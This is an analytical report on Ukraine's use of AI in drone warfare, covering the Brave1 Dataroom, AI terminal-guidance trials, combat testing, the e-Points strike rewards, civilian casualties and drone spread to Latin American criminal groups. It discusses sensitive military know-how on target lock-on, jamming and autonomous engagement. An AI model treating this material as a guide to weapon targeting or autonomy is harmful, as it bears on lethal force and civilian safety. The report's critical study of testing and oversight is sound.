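According to Asters, a company sends the ministry a letter with details of its management and proof that it has no ties to Russia and is not under sanctions. It must also belong to an eligible group, such as existing defence contractors or firms that the state regards as critical to the armed forces. The ministry has 30 days to review the proposal. If it agrees, the two sides sign an access agreement that sets out where and for how long the company may use the software. The agreement must also cover confidentiality, subcontractors, disputes, how the ministry will monitor the company, and the company's liability if it breaks the terms. Ukrainian companies get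 the licence free, and it is never exclusive, so no company can shut out its competitors by buying up the data.

The resolution also allows foreign defence authorities access under agreements with Ukraine, which is one way the technology can spread. Exports under the project need permission from Ukraine's export control service.

The ministry's Avengers Labs platform works on this principle. So does Brave1 Dataroom, which opened in January 2026 and focuses on AI for finding and intercepting aircraft and drones. Companies work there with selected ordinary and thermal images. Ruslan Prylypko of Aerorozvidka told CEPA that a company that wants to intercept Shahed drones needs thousands of pictures of Shaheds from different angles, and none of trenches. Giving the company only the Shahed pictures also means it learns less about the rest of the war. By May 2026, more than 100 companies were using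 the Dataroom to train over 80 models, according to Fedorov.

The arrangement gives Ukraine technical control similar to the companies' own. The ministry can withhold the data a supplier needs to make its next update, just as the supplier can withhold the update itself. This could give the ministry strong leverage over a drone startup whose models must keep up with new Russian camouflage. It would give little leverage over SpaceX, which does not need Ukrainian footage to run its satellites.

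The ministry's control also weakens once training is over. The company can't take the pictures, but it needs to take the trained model, which contains much of what made them valuable. The agreement can limit where the company uses the model, but the ministry would struggle to check what happens on the company's own computers, particularly abroad. The ministry could reduce the problem by requiring companies to register each trained version and by testing samples of the drones that carry it.

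Ukraine built the Brave1 Dataroom with Palantir. CEPA says the full battlefield database remains under the Ukrainian government's control, and there is no evidence that Palantir can take data out. But The Insider doesn't say who administers the platform or whether it would keep running without the company. Ukraine should settle both points in writing before it relies on the Dataroom for leverage over foreign suppliers, because Palantir is one of them.

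## What test-range and combat trials measure

A model can learn from footage to recognise a Russian lorry, but the army also needs to know whether a drone carrying that model can hit one. Ukraine's defence ministry and Brave1 tested this with drones that use AI terminal guidance and announced the results in September 2026. The ministry's *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones* calls it the first large test of the technology with a single scenario and clear criteria.

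Seven companies flew multirotor drones of at least 10 inches (usually the propeller size) with a payload of 2 kg or more. Each drone had to fly 2 km, detect and acquire a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away, and hit it while the pilot kept his hands off the controls. To pass, a team needed two hits in up to three attempts. Six passed, and the organisers recommended their products for purchase.

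This was a demanding test of tracking because the software had to follow the vehicle and keep correcting the drone's course without help. The ministry didn't publish speeds, but a drone flying at 70 km/h would take about 26 seconds to cover 500 metres, and a vehicle driving at 30 km/h would move more than 200 metres in that time.

### Who chose the target?

Published accounts differ on whether a person or the software chose the vehicle. The headline of RBC-Ukraine's *Дрон сам знаходить і знищує ціль* (2026) describes a drone that finds and destroys its target by itself. According to LB.ua's *Brave1 explains how it tests drone auto-targeting on moving ground targets*, the drone had to acquire the target independently, at which point the pilot let go of the controls. The ministry said that a human makes the decision to strike, but did not say who or what chose the vehicle.

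The Ukrainian verb for "acquire" also means "lock on", so it could describe a pilot's pixel lock. Most such systems seem to work this way. A deputy minister told Janes that the operator typically selects the target from 500 to 1,000 metres away, roughly where Russian jamming tends to begin. In March 2026 KSE Institute still described AI in Ukrainian defence technology as mainly "human-in-the-loop", meaning a person takes part in the decision. The pilot therefore probably chose the vehicle, and the software followed it.

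None of the accounts mentions a second vehicle on the range. If there was only one, even software that selected its own target had only one option, and a module that recognised armoured vehicles would have scored no better than one that followed anything that moved.

Brave1 says that soldiers will decide on each mission whether to use automatic guidance. The trial results would help a commander decide when the road is empty, but not when it has civilian traffic.

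### How much two hits out of three can tell a buyer

Suppose a drone hits with probability *p* on each attempt, independently of the others. The team can pass by hitting on the first two attempts, which has probability *p*². It can also pass with the sequence hit, miss, hit or the sequence miss, hit, hit, each of which has probability *p*²(1 − *p*). The total probability of passing is 3*p*² − 2*p*³.

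The table compares this rule with a stricter, hypothetical one that requires 16 hits in 20 attempts.

| True hit rate | Chance of passing with 2 hits in 3 | Chance of passing with 16 hits in 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 22% | Almost none |
| 50% | 50% | 0.6% |
| 70% | 78% | 24% |
| 80% | 90% | 63% |
| 90% | 97% | 96% |

A drone that hits its target half the time has an even chance of passing the September test. Under the stricter rule, it would almost certainly fail, while nearly every drone that hits 90% of the time would still pass.

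The results for the seven firms together are more informative. If all seven products were equally good, six passes would suggest a hit rate of about 76%. A shared hit rate of only 50% is unlikely, because at least six products would then pass in only about 6% of such trials. But with only seven results, the 95% confidence interval for the shared hit rate runs from about 45% to 97%. Even that range assumes that the attempts were independent, which is probably untrue of flights by one team on one day, in the same weather and against the same vehicle.

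The products can't all have been equally good, but the ministry didn't publish each firm's hits and misses, so a brigade can't tell a firm that hit twice in two attempts from one that needed all three attempts. The pass rate also doesn't describe the wider market, because the ministry hasn't explained how it chose these seven firms.

The ministry could have afforded a larger trial. Twenty attempts for each of the seven firms would use at most 140 drones, and Ukraine's procurement agency delivered about that many FPV drones every half hour in 2025. The larger drones in this trial cost more than an ordinary FPV, but 140 of them would still cost very little compared with an order for thousands of poor ones.

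### What the drones did not have to avoid

The published accounts of the September trial mention no jamming, decoys or civilian vehicles, though the organisers may have used jammers without announcing it. Jamming should matter less after lock-on, but before then it can degrade the pilot's video and prevent lock-on.

Brave1 has used jamming in other trials. In an earlier one, eight manufacturers flew a new type of FPV drone up to 25 km and attacked targets under several kinds of electronic interference, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Brave1 tests a new type of FPV drones in field trials*. Some of the drones completed the full cycle, but the ministry didn't say how many. Defence Industry Europe's *Brave1* describes a trial of more than 70 ground robots on a 10 km course, in which the makers didn't know the route and the jamming kept changing frequency. In November 2026,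 Brave1 and the ministry tested the jamming resistance of Ukrainian alternatives to the Mavic, a Chinese reconnaissance drone, according to UNN's *В Україні протестували аналоги Mavic* (2026).

The absence of civilian vehicles is more serious, because no other published Brave1 trial seems to have included them. To test whether the guidance software chooses wrong targets, the organisers would have to show it many things it should not attack. For example, a van could overtake the lorry the software had locked onto, or a tractor could cross in front of it. The organisers would then count how often the software switched to the civilian vehicle.

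The organisers would need many presentations to show that a module makes this error less than 1% of the time. A module with a true error rate of 1% has a probability of 0.99ⁿ of getting through *n* presentations without a mistake, which first drops below 5% when *n* is 299. The organisers would therefore need 299 presentations without an error to claim a rate below 1% with 95% confidence, or 473 if the module made one mistake.

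The September trial included at most 21 attempts. Even if a civilian van had driven beside the target every time and no drone had hit the van, the result would have ruled out only error rates above about 13%. A 1% error rate is not a very strict standard for a weapon in wide use. If brigades made 10,000 AI-guided attacks with a civilian vehicle close to the target, it would mean 100 attacks on the wrong vehicle.

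The presentations would also have to vary. Three hundred passes by the same white van in sunshine would be little evidence of how a module handles an ambulance at dusk. The ministry could reserve combat footage for much of this testing, as it could for checking updates. Recordings can't fully replace flights, because in the air each steering correction changes the camera's next view. The ministry could use video to reject the worst modules and flight-test only the rest.

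### Buying a weapon to test it in combat

Ukraine also tests new products in combat against Russian forces, and for years it did so without a proper procedure. Mykhailo Fedorov said as defence minister that innovations had reached the troops unsystematically because the ministry had no way to buy them for testing (dev.ua, *The Ministry of Defense has simplified the procurement of innovative technologies*). The Cabinet created a procedure for such purchases on 10 April 2026 with Resolution No. 489, which covers software as well as weapons.

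According to Asters, the ministry first collects problems from the armed forces and looks for products that might solve them. It considers each product's technical characteristics, how soldiers might use it, any earlier test results, how many items a combat test would need and which military units should receive them. It then decides whether to buy a limited quantity. The maker must justify its price, keep to the 25% cap on profit and confirm that it has no ties to Russia, Belarus or Iran.

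The chosen units then use the product in combat, and a report compares the results with the maker's claims and the soldiers' original problem. If the report is positive, the ministry can codify the product if necessary, add it to the army's supply requirements and order more.

The units that used the product probably write the report, or at least determine its conclusions. NACP's *The Ministry of Defense has developed a mechanism* (2026) says that units test the product and then decide how effective it was. They can attach photographs, audio, video, log files, intercepted radio traffic, data from reconnaissance equipment and verified open-source information. For AI terminal guidance, the log files may be the most useful evidence, because they could show what the pilot locked on to and whether the software kept tracking it. But if the maker encrypts its software, the unit may need the maker's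 help to read the logs.

Combat testing exposes a drone to real jamming, camouflage and tired crews, but the unit can't control the conditions. A skilled brigade may make an average product look good, and a commander may save a new drone for easy missions. The drone's camera stops at impact, so a unit may never learn that the vehicle it hit was civilian.

The comparison with the maker's claims also depends on what the maker chose to declare. Since March 2026, manufacturers have written and approved their own technical specifications, according to the law firm Sayenko Kharenko's summary, *Ukraine simplifies the codification of military products* (2026). The ministry can also buy tactical drones without the usual state quality checks. The maker instead certifies their quality and takes full responsibility for their declared characteristics, safety and condition. If a firm declares a lock-on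 range but not how often the system picks the wrong target, the unit has no declared error rate to compare with its own results.

The firm also has a lot to gain from a good report. The ministry says it directs 80% of drone funding to the systems that prove most effective in battlefield data and 20% to new technology. A favourable combat test could help a startup move from the smaller share to the larger one.

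### Test in Ukraine

Brave1 launched Test in Ukraine in July 2025, offering to test prototypes from companies in allied countries on the battlefield and send back detailed reports (Desmarais, 2025, *Foreign defense companies can now test weapons in Ukraine*). Digital State UA's *Ukraine Becomes Real-Time Lab for Global Military Innovation* reports that the German company Diehl had already completed the first trial, of a ground robot.

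The programme had received 45 applications by August 2025 (Kohanets, 2025, *Ukraine’s Brave1 Program Attracts 45 Foreign Firms*). Brave1's head said that by May 2026 hundreds of companies had applied and dozens of systems were in testing (UNN, 2026, *Western arms manufacturers are lining up to test their technologies*). On 1 July 2026, Airbus signed an agreement with Brave1 that will bring Airbus technologies into the programme (Airbus, 2026).

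A week earlier, the government had set out detailed rules in Resolution No. 829. The Innovation Development Fund, a state body, checks the company and finds a willing unit. The unit's commander decides to hold the test, with approval from higher headquarters and from the military body responsible for innovation. The company delivers its product free, with safety and operating instructions, and trains the soldiers if necessary. The ordinary rules for testing weapons don't apply, and the procedure includes no legal review.

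The unit can use the product only for the test and does not own it. A Ukrainian crew may therefore attack with a drone that still belongs to a foreign company. The commander has authority over the flight, but the company can keep technical control of the drone.

The unit writes the test report, but the company's specialists may record the results, fill in the technical sections and assess whether the product met its declared characteristics. Although their help is useful because soldiers may not know how to measure a neural network's performance, an independent engineer could do the same job without an interest in the outcome. A grant scheme in the same resolution requires the unit's commander to sign the test report, but the Test in Ukraine rules do not.

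Combat tests need even less documentation. The report may leave out the maker's declared characteristics, the test results, or both. Soldiers under fire can't be expected to take careful measurements, and some results may be too sensitive to share. But a report that omits both would contain little more than a product description and a recommendation, and nobody could use it to check whether the recommendation was sound.

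The public results are mostly favourable and come from people with an interest in the programme. The Dutch firm FIDUCIAL Defense used a Ukrainian interceptor drone to test software that detects, tracks and automatically engages aerial targets. Brave1 called it highly effective, according to UNITED24 Media's *Dutch Company FIDUCIAL Defense Tests AI Drone Target Acquisition System in Ukraine*, but didn't give the number of attempts or misses. Another participant, Occam, said testing let it "quickly move from what doesn't work to what does". UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Emerges as Global Battlefield Lab for Next Generation Drone Warfare* reports that Occam's software now flies on Ukrainian-made drones.

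### Western drones that failed at the front

Journalists have documented failures that official announcements tend to leave out. The Wall Street Journal reported in April 2024 that most small drones from American startups had performed poorly in Ukraine. Skydio, a Californian maker of reconnaissance drones, had sent hundreds there, and Russian jamming threw many off course. The US Army had already chosen a version of the same drone, so its approval didn't guarantee that the drone would work against Russian jamming. Skydio's chief executive, Adam Bry, conceded that the drone had not been very successful at the front. The company designed its successor, the X10, with Ukrainian conditions in mind.

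In November 2025 the same newspaper reported on the Altius, an attack drone from the American company Anduril. Soldiers in Ukraine's security service found that it crashed and missed its targets, and they stopped using it in 2024. Anduril replied that failures are normal when a company develops weapons quickly, and that the reported problems did not show a fundamental flaw.

Anduril's reply is reasonable for a test range, where a crash costs money and engineers learn from it, but less convincing for a unit at the front that was relying on the drone. Neither newspaper report gives enough data to calculate a failure rate or compare these drones with Ukrainian ones, which also crash and miss their targets.

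Oleksii Vyskub, Ukraine's first deputy defence minister, attributes the difference to speed. He said Ukrainian makers often update their drones every three months, while many Western firms change a design only after a long review. He could name just one Western company ready to keep up, and he urged the others to station staff in Ukraine permanently. Vyskub has an interest in attracting those firms, but his explanation fits the experience of Skydio, which needed a new model to deal with the jamming.

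Combat testing works well for finding faults that make a drone crash or miss, because the crew sees the result and can tell the maker the same day. It works much less well when a drone hits the wrong vehicle, because the hit may look like a success from a distance.

### Does delay cost more lives than haste?

Prime Minister Yuliia Svyrydenko defended Resolution No. 489 by arguing that innovations can go out of date while they wait for central procurement (Ukrinform's *Ukraine eases procurement rules for testing innovative weapons in combat*). She has a strong case, given how quickly Russian forces adapt. Raising a drone's hit rate from 40% to 76% cuts the average number of flights per hit from 2.5 to about 1.3, which saves drones and gives Russian troops less time to find and attack the crew. The gain at the front may be smaller, because the 76% comes from a test range.

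On 25 November 2026 the government simplified codification again, allowing the army to admit new jamming equipment within 10 days of its tests, according to UNN's *В Україні спростили кодифікацію нових оборонних розробок* (2026).

NACP found that the draft of Resolution No. 489 didn't specify the grounds on which officials could decide to buy an innovative product, which left room for corruption. The ministry corrected this before the Cabinet adopted the resolution and still kept the fast procedure, so some safeguards evidently add little delay.

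The danger to civilians is harder to assess. The OECD incident database entry *Ukraine Launches Platform for Foreign AI-Enabled Weapons Testing in Active War Zone* classes Test in Ukraine as a hazard and notes no reported harm. The entry is AI-written and doesn't represent the OECD's official view. The lack of reported harm is also weak evidence that civilians are safe, because the test reports are not public and need not mention civilians.

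Defenders of fast testing could reply that AI guidance should be compared with the weapons soldiers would use instead. A pilot with a poor video feed also mistakes vans for army lorries, and a jammed drone without guidance can crash anywhere. If AI guidance makes fewer mistakes than pilots do, withholding it could lead to more deaths among civilians as well as soldiers. But nobody has published an error rate for pilots or for AI guidance. The ministry could get a first estimate by testing pilots and guidance modules on the same recorded attacks.

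The argument from delay is persuasive for the parts of testing that take months, but a module could process 299 ten-second video clips of civilian vehicles in about 50 minutes. Preparing the clips would take longer, but the ministry would need to do it only once and then update them occasionally.

The risk also depends on the target. Autonomous interceptors went into wider use after combat tests in the Kharkiv region, according to Defence Industry Europe's *Ukraine scales autonomous interceptor drones able to engage Shahed-type UAVs*. Ukraine has kept its airspace closed to civilian flights since 2022, so an interceptor is unlikely to encounter an airliner. However, debris can still kill people below, and the software could mistake a Ukrainian drone for a Russian one. A drone attacking vehicles on a village road is much more likely to encounter civilians.

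The ministry could therefore let interceptors go to combat testing quickly but require guidance modules for ground attack to pass the video test first. It could also limit the modules' first combat tests to places that civilians have left, and write that limit into the order that sends the modules to a unit. Otherwise each brigade has to decide where an unproven module is safe to use, based on little more than the maker's specifications.

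## What battlefield records show about command and civilian harm

Finding out what an AI-guided drone attack on a village road hit, and who chose the target, depends on what the crew, the ministry or outside monitors recorded. Ukrainian troops upload video of their strikes to Delta, the ministry's battle management system, and specialists at Brave1 check it, according to Averre (2026), in *Ukraine kept its battlefield receipts for allied cashback*. By 19 November, the ministry had claimed more than two million drone hits for 2026.

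### Who holds the records

The table lists the main records. The entry on who else may see mission logs is an inference from how armies normally work.

| Record | Who holds it | Who else may see it |
|---|---|---|
| Drone video | The unit, and the ministry once the unit uploads it | Brave1's reviewers; outsiders only if somebody publishes it |
| Mission logs, which the 2025 guidelines recommend keeping | The brigade | Higher headquarters and military investigators |
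| Strike reports in Delta | The ministry | Users with the right permissions, and Brave1's reviewers |
| Casualty files | United Nations monitors | The public, but only totals and selected cases |

Allied governments have better access to Ukraine's battlefield imagery than the UN has had. On 18 November 2026, Denmark's Defence AI Centre gained the right to train its systems on Avengers Labs, whose labelled images come mostly from Delta. *Deadly Drones* (2025), a study by the UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine, covers short-range drone attacks up to April 2025. The mission, which investigates harm to civilians, had no Ukrainian drone footage to review for the study because nobody had made any public. It had more than 100 videos from Russian drones, which pro-Russian channels had posted online.

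Ukraine has good reasons to keep its footage secret, since a video can reveal a crew's location and how the crew operates. But the ministry already lets companies use images without copying them, and it could let UN monitors watch footage of selected strikes on similar terms.

### What the performance claims leave out

In September 2026, the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine announced that AI-guided hits had risen tenfold since the start of the year, but it gave no starting number. Its totals for all drones, which Averre reports, rose from about 105,800 hits in January to 257,264 in October, a factor of 2.4. If both claims are right, the share of hits that used AI guidance roughly quadrupled, but without a starting number, that could mean a rise from 1% to 4% or from 10% to 40%.

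The claim also doesn't include how many AI-guided drones crews flew. If they flew ten times as many, hits would rise tenfold without any improvement in the guidance. The official's 2024 hit rate for manually flown drones shouldn't be compared with the hit rate from the September trial, because the 2024 rate comes from a front where signals were jammed and the trial took place on a test range.

Even figures from the same front could mislead. Crews may save their guidance modules for the most heavily jammed places, which would make the modules look worse than they are, or commanders may give them to the best pilots, which would make them look better. A brigade could avoid both problems by deciding at random whether to use guidance on otherwise similar missions. About 100 flights with guidance and 100 without would usually be enough to detect an increase in the hit rate from 40% to 60%.

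UNITED24 Media reports 2025 figures for Avengers of 2.2 seconds per item and about 70% of enemy equipment found, but these figures don't count false alerts. Suppose drones film 100 military vehicles and 900 civilian ones. At 70%, the software finds 70 of the military vehicles. If it also mistakes 5% of the civilian vehicles for military ones, it raises 45 false alerts, and nearly four in ten of its alerts are wrong. Averre reports that Avengers now analyses more than 100,000 video streams a month, so even a low error rate could give reviewers many civilian vehicles to reject.

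The figure of more than 2,000 targets a day through Delta comes from an August 2025 social media post by Denys Shmyhal, then defence minister, reported by Rozouvan. It is out of date, since the October 2026 total works out at about 8,300 hits a day. The two numbers also measure different things, because Shmyhal wrote of targets destroyed, while a hit only means that the drone struck its intended target. Neither number measures how many of those targets a crew would have found without Delta.

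### Points for confirmed strikes

Much of this video exists because units are rewarded for submitting it. Under the Army of Drones Bonus scheme, also called ePoints, a unit earns points for confirmed strikes and spends them on equipment in Brave1's online marketplace. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Ukraine turns war into a video game* (2026), a reprinted Washington Post report, says each claim needs at least two supporting videos. In one claim from April, the attack drone's camera filmed a Russian soldier until the picture cut out, and a surveillance drone then filmed his motionless body.

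The e-Points scheme began with drone strikes and later expanded to reconnaissance and ground robots. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Updated e-Points system* adds snipers, mobile air defence crews and army aviation.

The ministry keeps the point value of each target secret, but Mykhailo Fedorov wrote in 2025 that an infantryman was worth 12 points. A Russian drone operator is worth twice as much as an infantryman, according to UNN's *Ministry of Defense doubles "bonuses" for destroying enemy drone operators*.

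The National Guard had accumulated more than 1.7 million points worth $195 million by November 2026, according to Ukrinform's *Нацгвардія накопичила на Brave1 Market понад 1,7 мільйона балів за бойові результати* (2026). That makes a point worth about $115 and the points for an infantryman worth about $1,400. CSIS figures imply that an ordinary FPV drone cost roughly $500 in 2025. At these prices, a unit would earn back the cost of its drones if a little over a third of them killed or badly wounded a soldier. A hundred drones would cost $50,000 and earn about $41,000 in points if 30% succeeded, or about $69,000 if 50% did.

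Units earn points for confirmed hits on Russian targets, so AI guidance that raises the hit rate increases what they can buy next. This gives brigades a strong reason to use it, but nothing in the published rules suggests that a unit loses points when its drone hits a civilian van.

### How points change what units buy and attack

More than 400 units used points to order equipment worth over 33 billion hryvnias (roughly $750 million) in less than a year, according to Delo.ua's *Підрозділи ЗСУ за бойові бали замовили техніки на понад 33 млрд грн*. Units choose the products themselves, so makers have to persuade brigades as well as officials. Units can choose Ukrainian FPV drones that have not gone through codification, according to dev.ua's *e-points 2.0*.

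Successful units gain the most. If points follow the same pattern as confirmed hits, about 50 of some 400 drone units receive most of the equipment bought with points. That makes sense if those units are better at flying drones, but a unit may also do badly because it is short of drones or faces few Russians. The ministry limits this problem by delivering the equipment on top of normal state supply, as Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s “points-for-kills” procurement system has delivered 181,000 items to the front* reports.

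The state can also influence target choice without giving an order. In autumn 2025 officials doubled the points for killing or gravely wounding a soldier. In January 2026 President Zelensky called about 50,000 Russian losses a month the "optimal level", because it would exceed the number of replacements Russia could send. On 4 December the ministry announced that short-range air defence units would get five times as many points for downing a jet-powered Geran-4 or Geran-5 drone as for an ordinary piston-engine Shahed (Laichter, 2026, *Ukraine offers fivefold reward points to military units for downing jet drones*).

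A crew's commander still assigns the mission. But if a lorry and a drone operator are both within range and the unit badly needs equipment, the rewards the ministry sets for each target may affect which one he picks. That incentive reaches the unit directly from officials in Kyiv, not through the chain of command.

It is hard to measure how much the points have changed what crews attack. Andrii Hrytseniuk, the head of Brave1, says battlefield conditions forced crews to target soldiers more, because Russia had pulled its equipment back from the front and was sending in small groups of infantry. Under those conditions, crews would probably have attacked more infantry even if the points had stayed the same.

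### Does the scheme reward the wrong things?

*Ukraine gamifies war with drone kill points* (Shevko, 2025) describes a soldier writing the day's tally on a whiteboard: three armoured vehicles, eleven infantrymen and two motorcycles. Critics find it repugnant to turn deaths into a score. Hrytseniuk defends the system on practical grounds: "The more you destroy, the more you receive." An army with too few drones has to decide which units get them, and recent results are a better guide than a commander's connections. The reward also goes to the unit as equipment, so pilots do not earn money for killing.

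Michael Kofman, a military analyst at the Carnegie Endowment, makes a different criticism. He told The Washington Post that killing infantry won't be enough to win the war, and that Ukraine most needs to expand its strikes further behind the front. A scheme that rewarded infantry kills too highly could draw crews away from those targets. The ministry can address this criticism by changing the rewards, as it did for jet-powered drones.

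A more serious problem is that published descriptions of verification cover whether a strike succeeded but not whether it was lawful. A motionless body is easier to confirm on video than a serious wound, so a crew could be tempted to attack a wounded soldier again, even though IHL protects soldiers too badly hurt to fight. Reviewers may well reject claims when they see a civilian or a surrendering soldier, and the ministry could show this by publishing how many claims they reject and why.

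Brave1 funds makers, runs the marketplace where units spend their points, and also checks the videos that earn those points. Nothing suggests that it favours the companies it has funded, but people would have more reason to trust the results if an independent military office rechecked a random sample of claims.

Still, the scheme has produced information the ministry used to lack. CSIS found in 2025 that the ministry struggled to collect data on drone performance because units and charities bought so many of the drones. But units have no reason to submit misses for points, so the ministry can't calculate a drone's hit rate from their claims.

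### Civilians killed by short-range drones

UN monitors start with the victims rather than the targets. They visit attack sites, interview survivors, medical staff and officials, and count a casualty when they have reasonable grounds to believe the account. They define short-range drones as small remote-controlled aircraft, including first-person-view (FPV) drones and drones that drop grenades, and count long-range attack drones separately.

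The table combines UN counts from several publications. The 2025 total comes from UN News' *Ukraine* (2026), the count for the first half of 2026 from Dengi.ua's *Drone and Missile Attacks* (2026), the July count from Frontliner's *The drone sees its target* (2026), and the September count from EconoTimes' *UN Says Ukraine Civilian Casualties Rose 85% in September* (2026). The October count comes from the UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine's *Protection of Civilians in Armed Conflict — October 2026* (2026).

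| Period | Civilians killed by short-range drones | Civilians injured |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | At least 580 | 3,000 |
| January–June 2026 | 418 | 2,437 |
| July 2026 | 111 | 710 |
| September 2026 | 87 | 475 |
| October 2026 | 68 | 380 |

Even excluding August, short-range drones killed at least 684 civilians in the first ten months of 2026, more than in all of 2025. July was the worst month of the war so far. The decline since then is weak evidence about drone technology, because the mission links part of the fall in casualties in Kherson region to a temporary local ceasefire.

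Most of the known victims were in territory that Ukraine controls. *Deadly Drones* attributes 89% of the casualties up to April 2025 to Russian attacks there. The other 11%, 61 people killed and 282 injured, were in occupied territory. The UN put the share in government-held territory at 95% in March 2026. In the occupied city of Horlivka, drones hit two public buses on 8 December 2024 and injured five people, at least four of them over 60. A week later, a drone killed a 66-year-old man in a civilian car. The study doesn't identify who carried out these attacks, but it was most likely Ukrainian crews.

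The mission has no access to occupied territory, so its figures probably understate the harm there. For October 2026, it verified 12 civilian deaths in occupied territory from all weapons, while Russian authorities claimed at least 90 people were killed. It couldn't verify most of the Russian claims, and the authorities have an interest in making them. The true number may be well above 12 but still far below 90.

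Neither *Deadly Drones* nor the mission's monthly summaries separate AI-guided strikes from manually flown ones. Witnesses can hear a drone and see it dive, but they can't tell whether a pilot or software is steering. Investigators might find a guidance module in the wreckage, or the attacker's video might show a box around a locked target. Otherwise, investigators would need the army's records. The UN cases document attacks on civilian vehicles, but they can't show whether guidance software caused any of them. Friendly fire is even harder for outsiders to study, because the same army holds the footage and knows who the victims were.

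The evidence about human pilots is much clearer. Russian operators in Kherson region followed buses along their usual routes and dropped munitions through the roof vents. One operator dropped a shell on a 68-year-old man who had got out of his car, pulled at his grey hair to show his age and put up his hands. The Independent International Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine (2025) found that Russian authorities had systematically coordinated such attacks to drive civilians from their homes. The operators could see their targets on live video and chose civilians, so a promise that a human will decide each strike does not by itself protect civilians.

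*Deadly Drones* reports that about two-thirds of drone casualties were men, compared with 50–55% for other weapons in Kherson region. The study suggests that operators may assume without checking that men are soldiers. If an army labelled such strikes as hits on infantry and trained a model on them, the model could learn the same assumption.

The mission recommends that armies assess every short-range drone operation afterwards, change their tactics based on the results, and investigate and prosecute violations. Ukraine already has much of the video needed for this. When Brave1's reviewers check a claim for points, they could refer doubtful strikes to military lawyers.

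### Could the records prove that a human decided?

The ministry says a human makes the decision to strike. To test that for any one attack, an investigator would have to establish who chose the target, when, and whether they could still have stopped the attack.

When a pilot uses pixel lock, the control station could log the account, the time and the image on the screen at that moment. That would be good evidence that a person chose the target, although a crew might share one account. An order in Delta could show that a commander assigned the mission, but commanders probably give many orders by voice. Video alone is weaker evidence, because footage of a drone flying into a lorry looks much the same whether the pilot or the software picked the lorry.

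A pilot can call off an attack only while the radio link works. Suppose the log shows that the drone locked on to its target 20 seconds before impact and lost the link 12 seconds before impact. The pilot had eight seconds to call off the attack. After that, the drone's video no longer reached the ground, and the explosion probably destroyed any log on board. The period when the software acts alone therefore leaves the least evidence. A surveillance drone can film it from outside, so the points scheme's requirement for a second video may also help investigators.

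The claim for points from April shows why those seconds matter. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, the Russian soldier saw the drone when it was nearly upon him, threw his hands above his head and began to run. IHL forbids an attack on a soldier who clearly shows that he wants to surrender, unless he fights on or tries to escape. This soldier may have been surrendering or just panicking. The Inquirer does not say that the drone used AI guidance. An investigator could ask whether the pilot of a manually flown drone had time to turn away, but a pilot whose drone had lost its link after lock-on would not have seen the raised hands.

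The official statement would be hardest to verify for the Hornet, which reportedly selects and attacks a target by itself if it loses contact with its base. If it did so, the records might show that a person launched it and approved the area, but they could not show that a person chose the target.

One well-documented strike also wouldn't prove the ministry's general claim. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one AI-guided attack in a thousand lacked a human decision, an auditor would need complete records of about 3,000 randomly chosen attacks, all showing a human decision. That number is manageable for an army that records more than 8,000 drone hits a day. The auditor would have to sample from all AI-guided flights, including misses and drones that lost contact, because units claim points only for strikes they want the ministry to see.

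## What tracing and case reports show about spread beyond the war

Ukraine's army could in principle audit its own AI-guided attacks, but not a drone, program or trained pilot that has left its control. How far each spreads depends largely on how easily others can copy it and whether anyone can get it back. The entries in this table are inferences from how the products work.

| What spreads | How easily others can copy it | Whether anyone can recall it | Main control |
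|---|---|---|---|
| Finished drone | With some effort | Only by finding it | Export licences and army stock records |
| Guidance module | The hardware fairly easily, the encrypted software with difficulty | Only by finding it, unless the maker built in a remote lock or expiry date | Export licences and the maker's technical control |
| Code and trained models | Perfectly, within minutes | No | Secrecy, contracts and export licences |
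| Battlefield data | Perfectly, once it leaves the ministry's platform | The ministry can end access but can't recall copies | The ministry's access rules |
| Skilled people | Slowly, by training others | No | Military discipline while they serve, then mostly pay and criminal law |

### Armed drones in Latin America

Criminal groups were arming drones well before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. *Crime by Drone* (Ginn and Goodwin, 2025), a study for the Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime, dates the Mexican cartels' first armed drones to 2017, a year after Islamic State began modifying drones in Iraq and Syria. In 2019, Colombia's armed forces stopped two drones carrying explosives, according to *Uncrewed aircraft systems with explosive payloads* (2026), a paper by the UN Mine Action Service (UNMAS).

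ACLED, an organisation that records political violence, counted around 670 armed-drone events in Latin America from 2018, more than 72% of them between January 2025 and 21 August 2026. Amaya reports these figures for CNN in *Drones are becoming organized crime's weapon of choice in Latin America*. The timing of this steep rise fits the idea that criminals learned from Ukraine, but drones also became cheaper and easier to buy. UNMAS also gives a local cause, the March 2024 breakdown of a ceasefire between the Colombian government and one of its opponents.

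Counts of drone attacks in Colombia differ. The Guardian's *Drones reshape war in Colombia as deaths and injuries mount* (2026) reports that ACLED recorded 1 attack in 2023, 38 in 2024 and 149 in 2025, while the defence ministry recorded none, 61 and 333. Ynetnews' *Colombian cartels send recruits to Ukraine to master killer drones* (2026) gives the ministry's total for 2024 and 2025 as 264, not 394. The ministry may have changed what it counts as an attack. Both sets of yearly counts rise sharply, so the increase is real, though its size is uncertain.

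Ynetnews gives official figures of 15 soldiers killed and 153 wounded in those two years. UNMAS appears to attribute far more military casualties to drones, including 464 in 2023, but that figure must include other causes because the ministry recorded no drone attacks that year. In 2024 a drone dropped a grenade on a football match in the Cauca region, killing a 10-year-old boy and wounding 12 other people.

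There is no good evidence of AI guidance in these attacks. UNMAS describes the armed groups' drones as "mainly remote operated" and mentions autonomy only as a concern for the future. The only attack drone in its paper with an autonomous mode belongs to the Colombian state. ACLED's *Latin America and Caribbean Overview November 2025* (2025) reports that the criminal organisation Comando Vermelho used drones carrying explosives during police raids in Brazil in October 2025, without mentioning AI.

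Accounts conflict over how far criminals have copied Ukrainian methods. The experts Amaya consulted knew of no criminal group in the region using drones that crash into their targets. But Harici's *Colombian gangs infiltrate Ukraine to gain drone warfare expertise* cites a soldier in Ukraine who said that first-person-view drones were being used in Colombia, and Ginn and Goodwin report that Mexican criminals have fibre-optic drones. Both accounts could be right, since a pilot with video goggles can drop a grenade and fly the drone home instead of crashing it. A person steers the drone in both kinds of attack.

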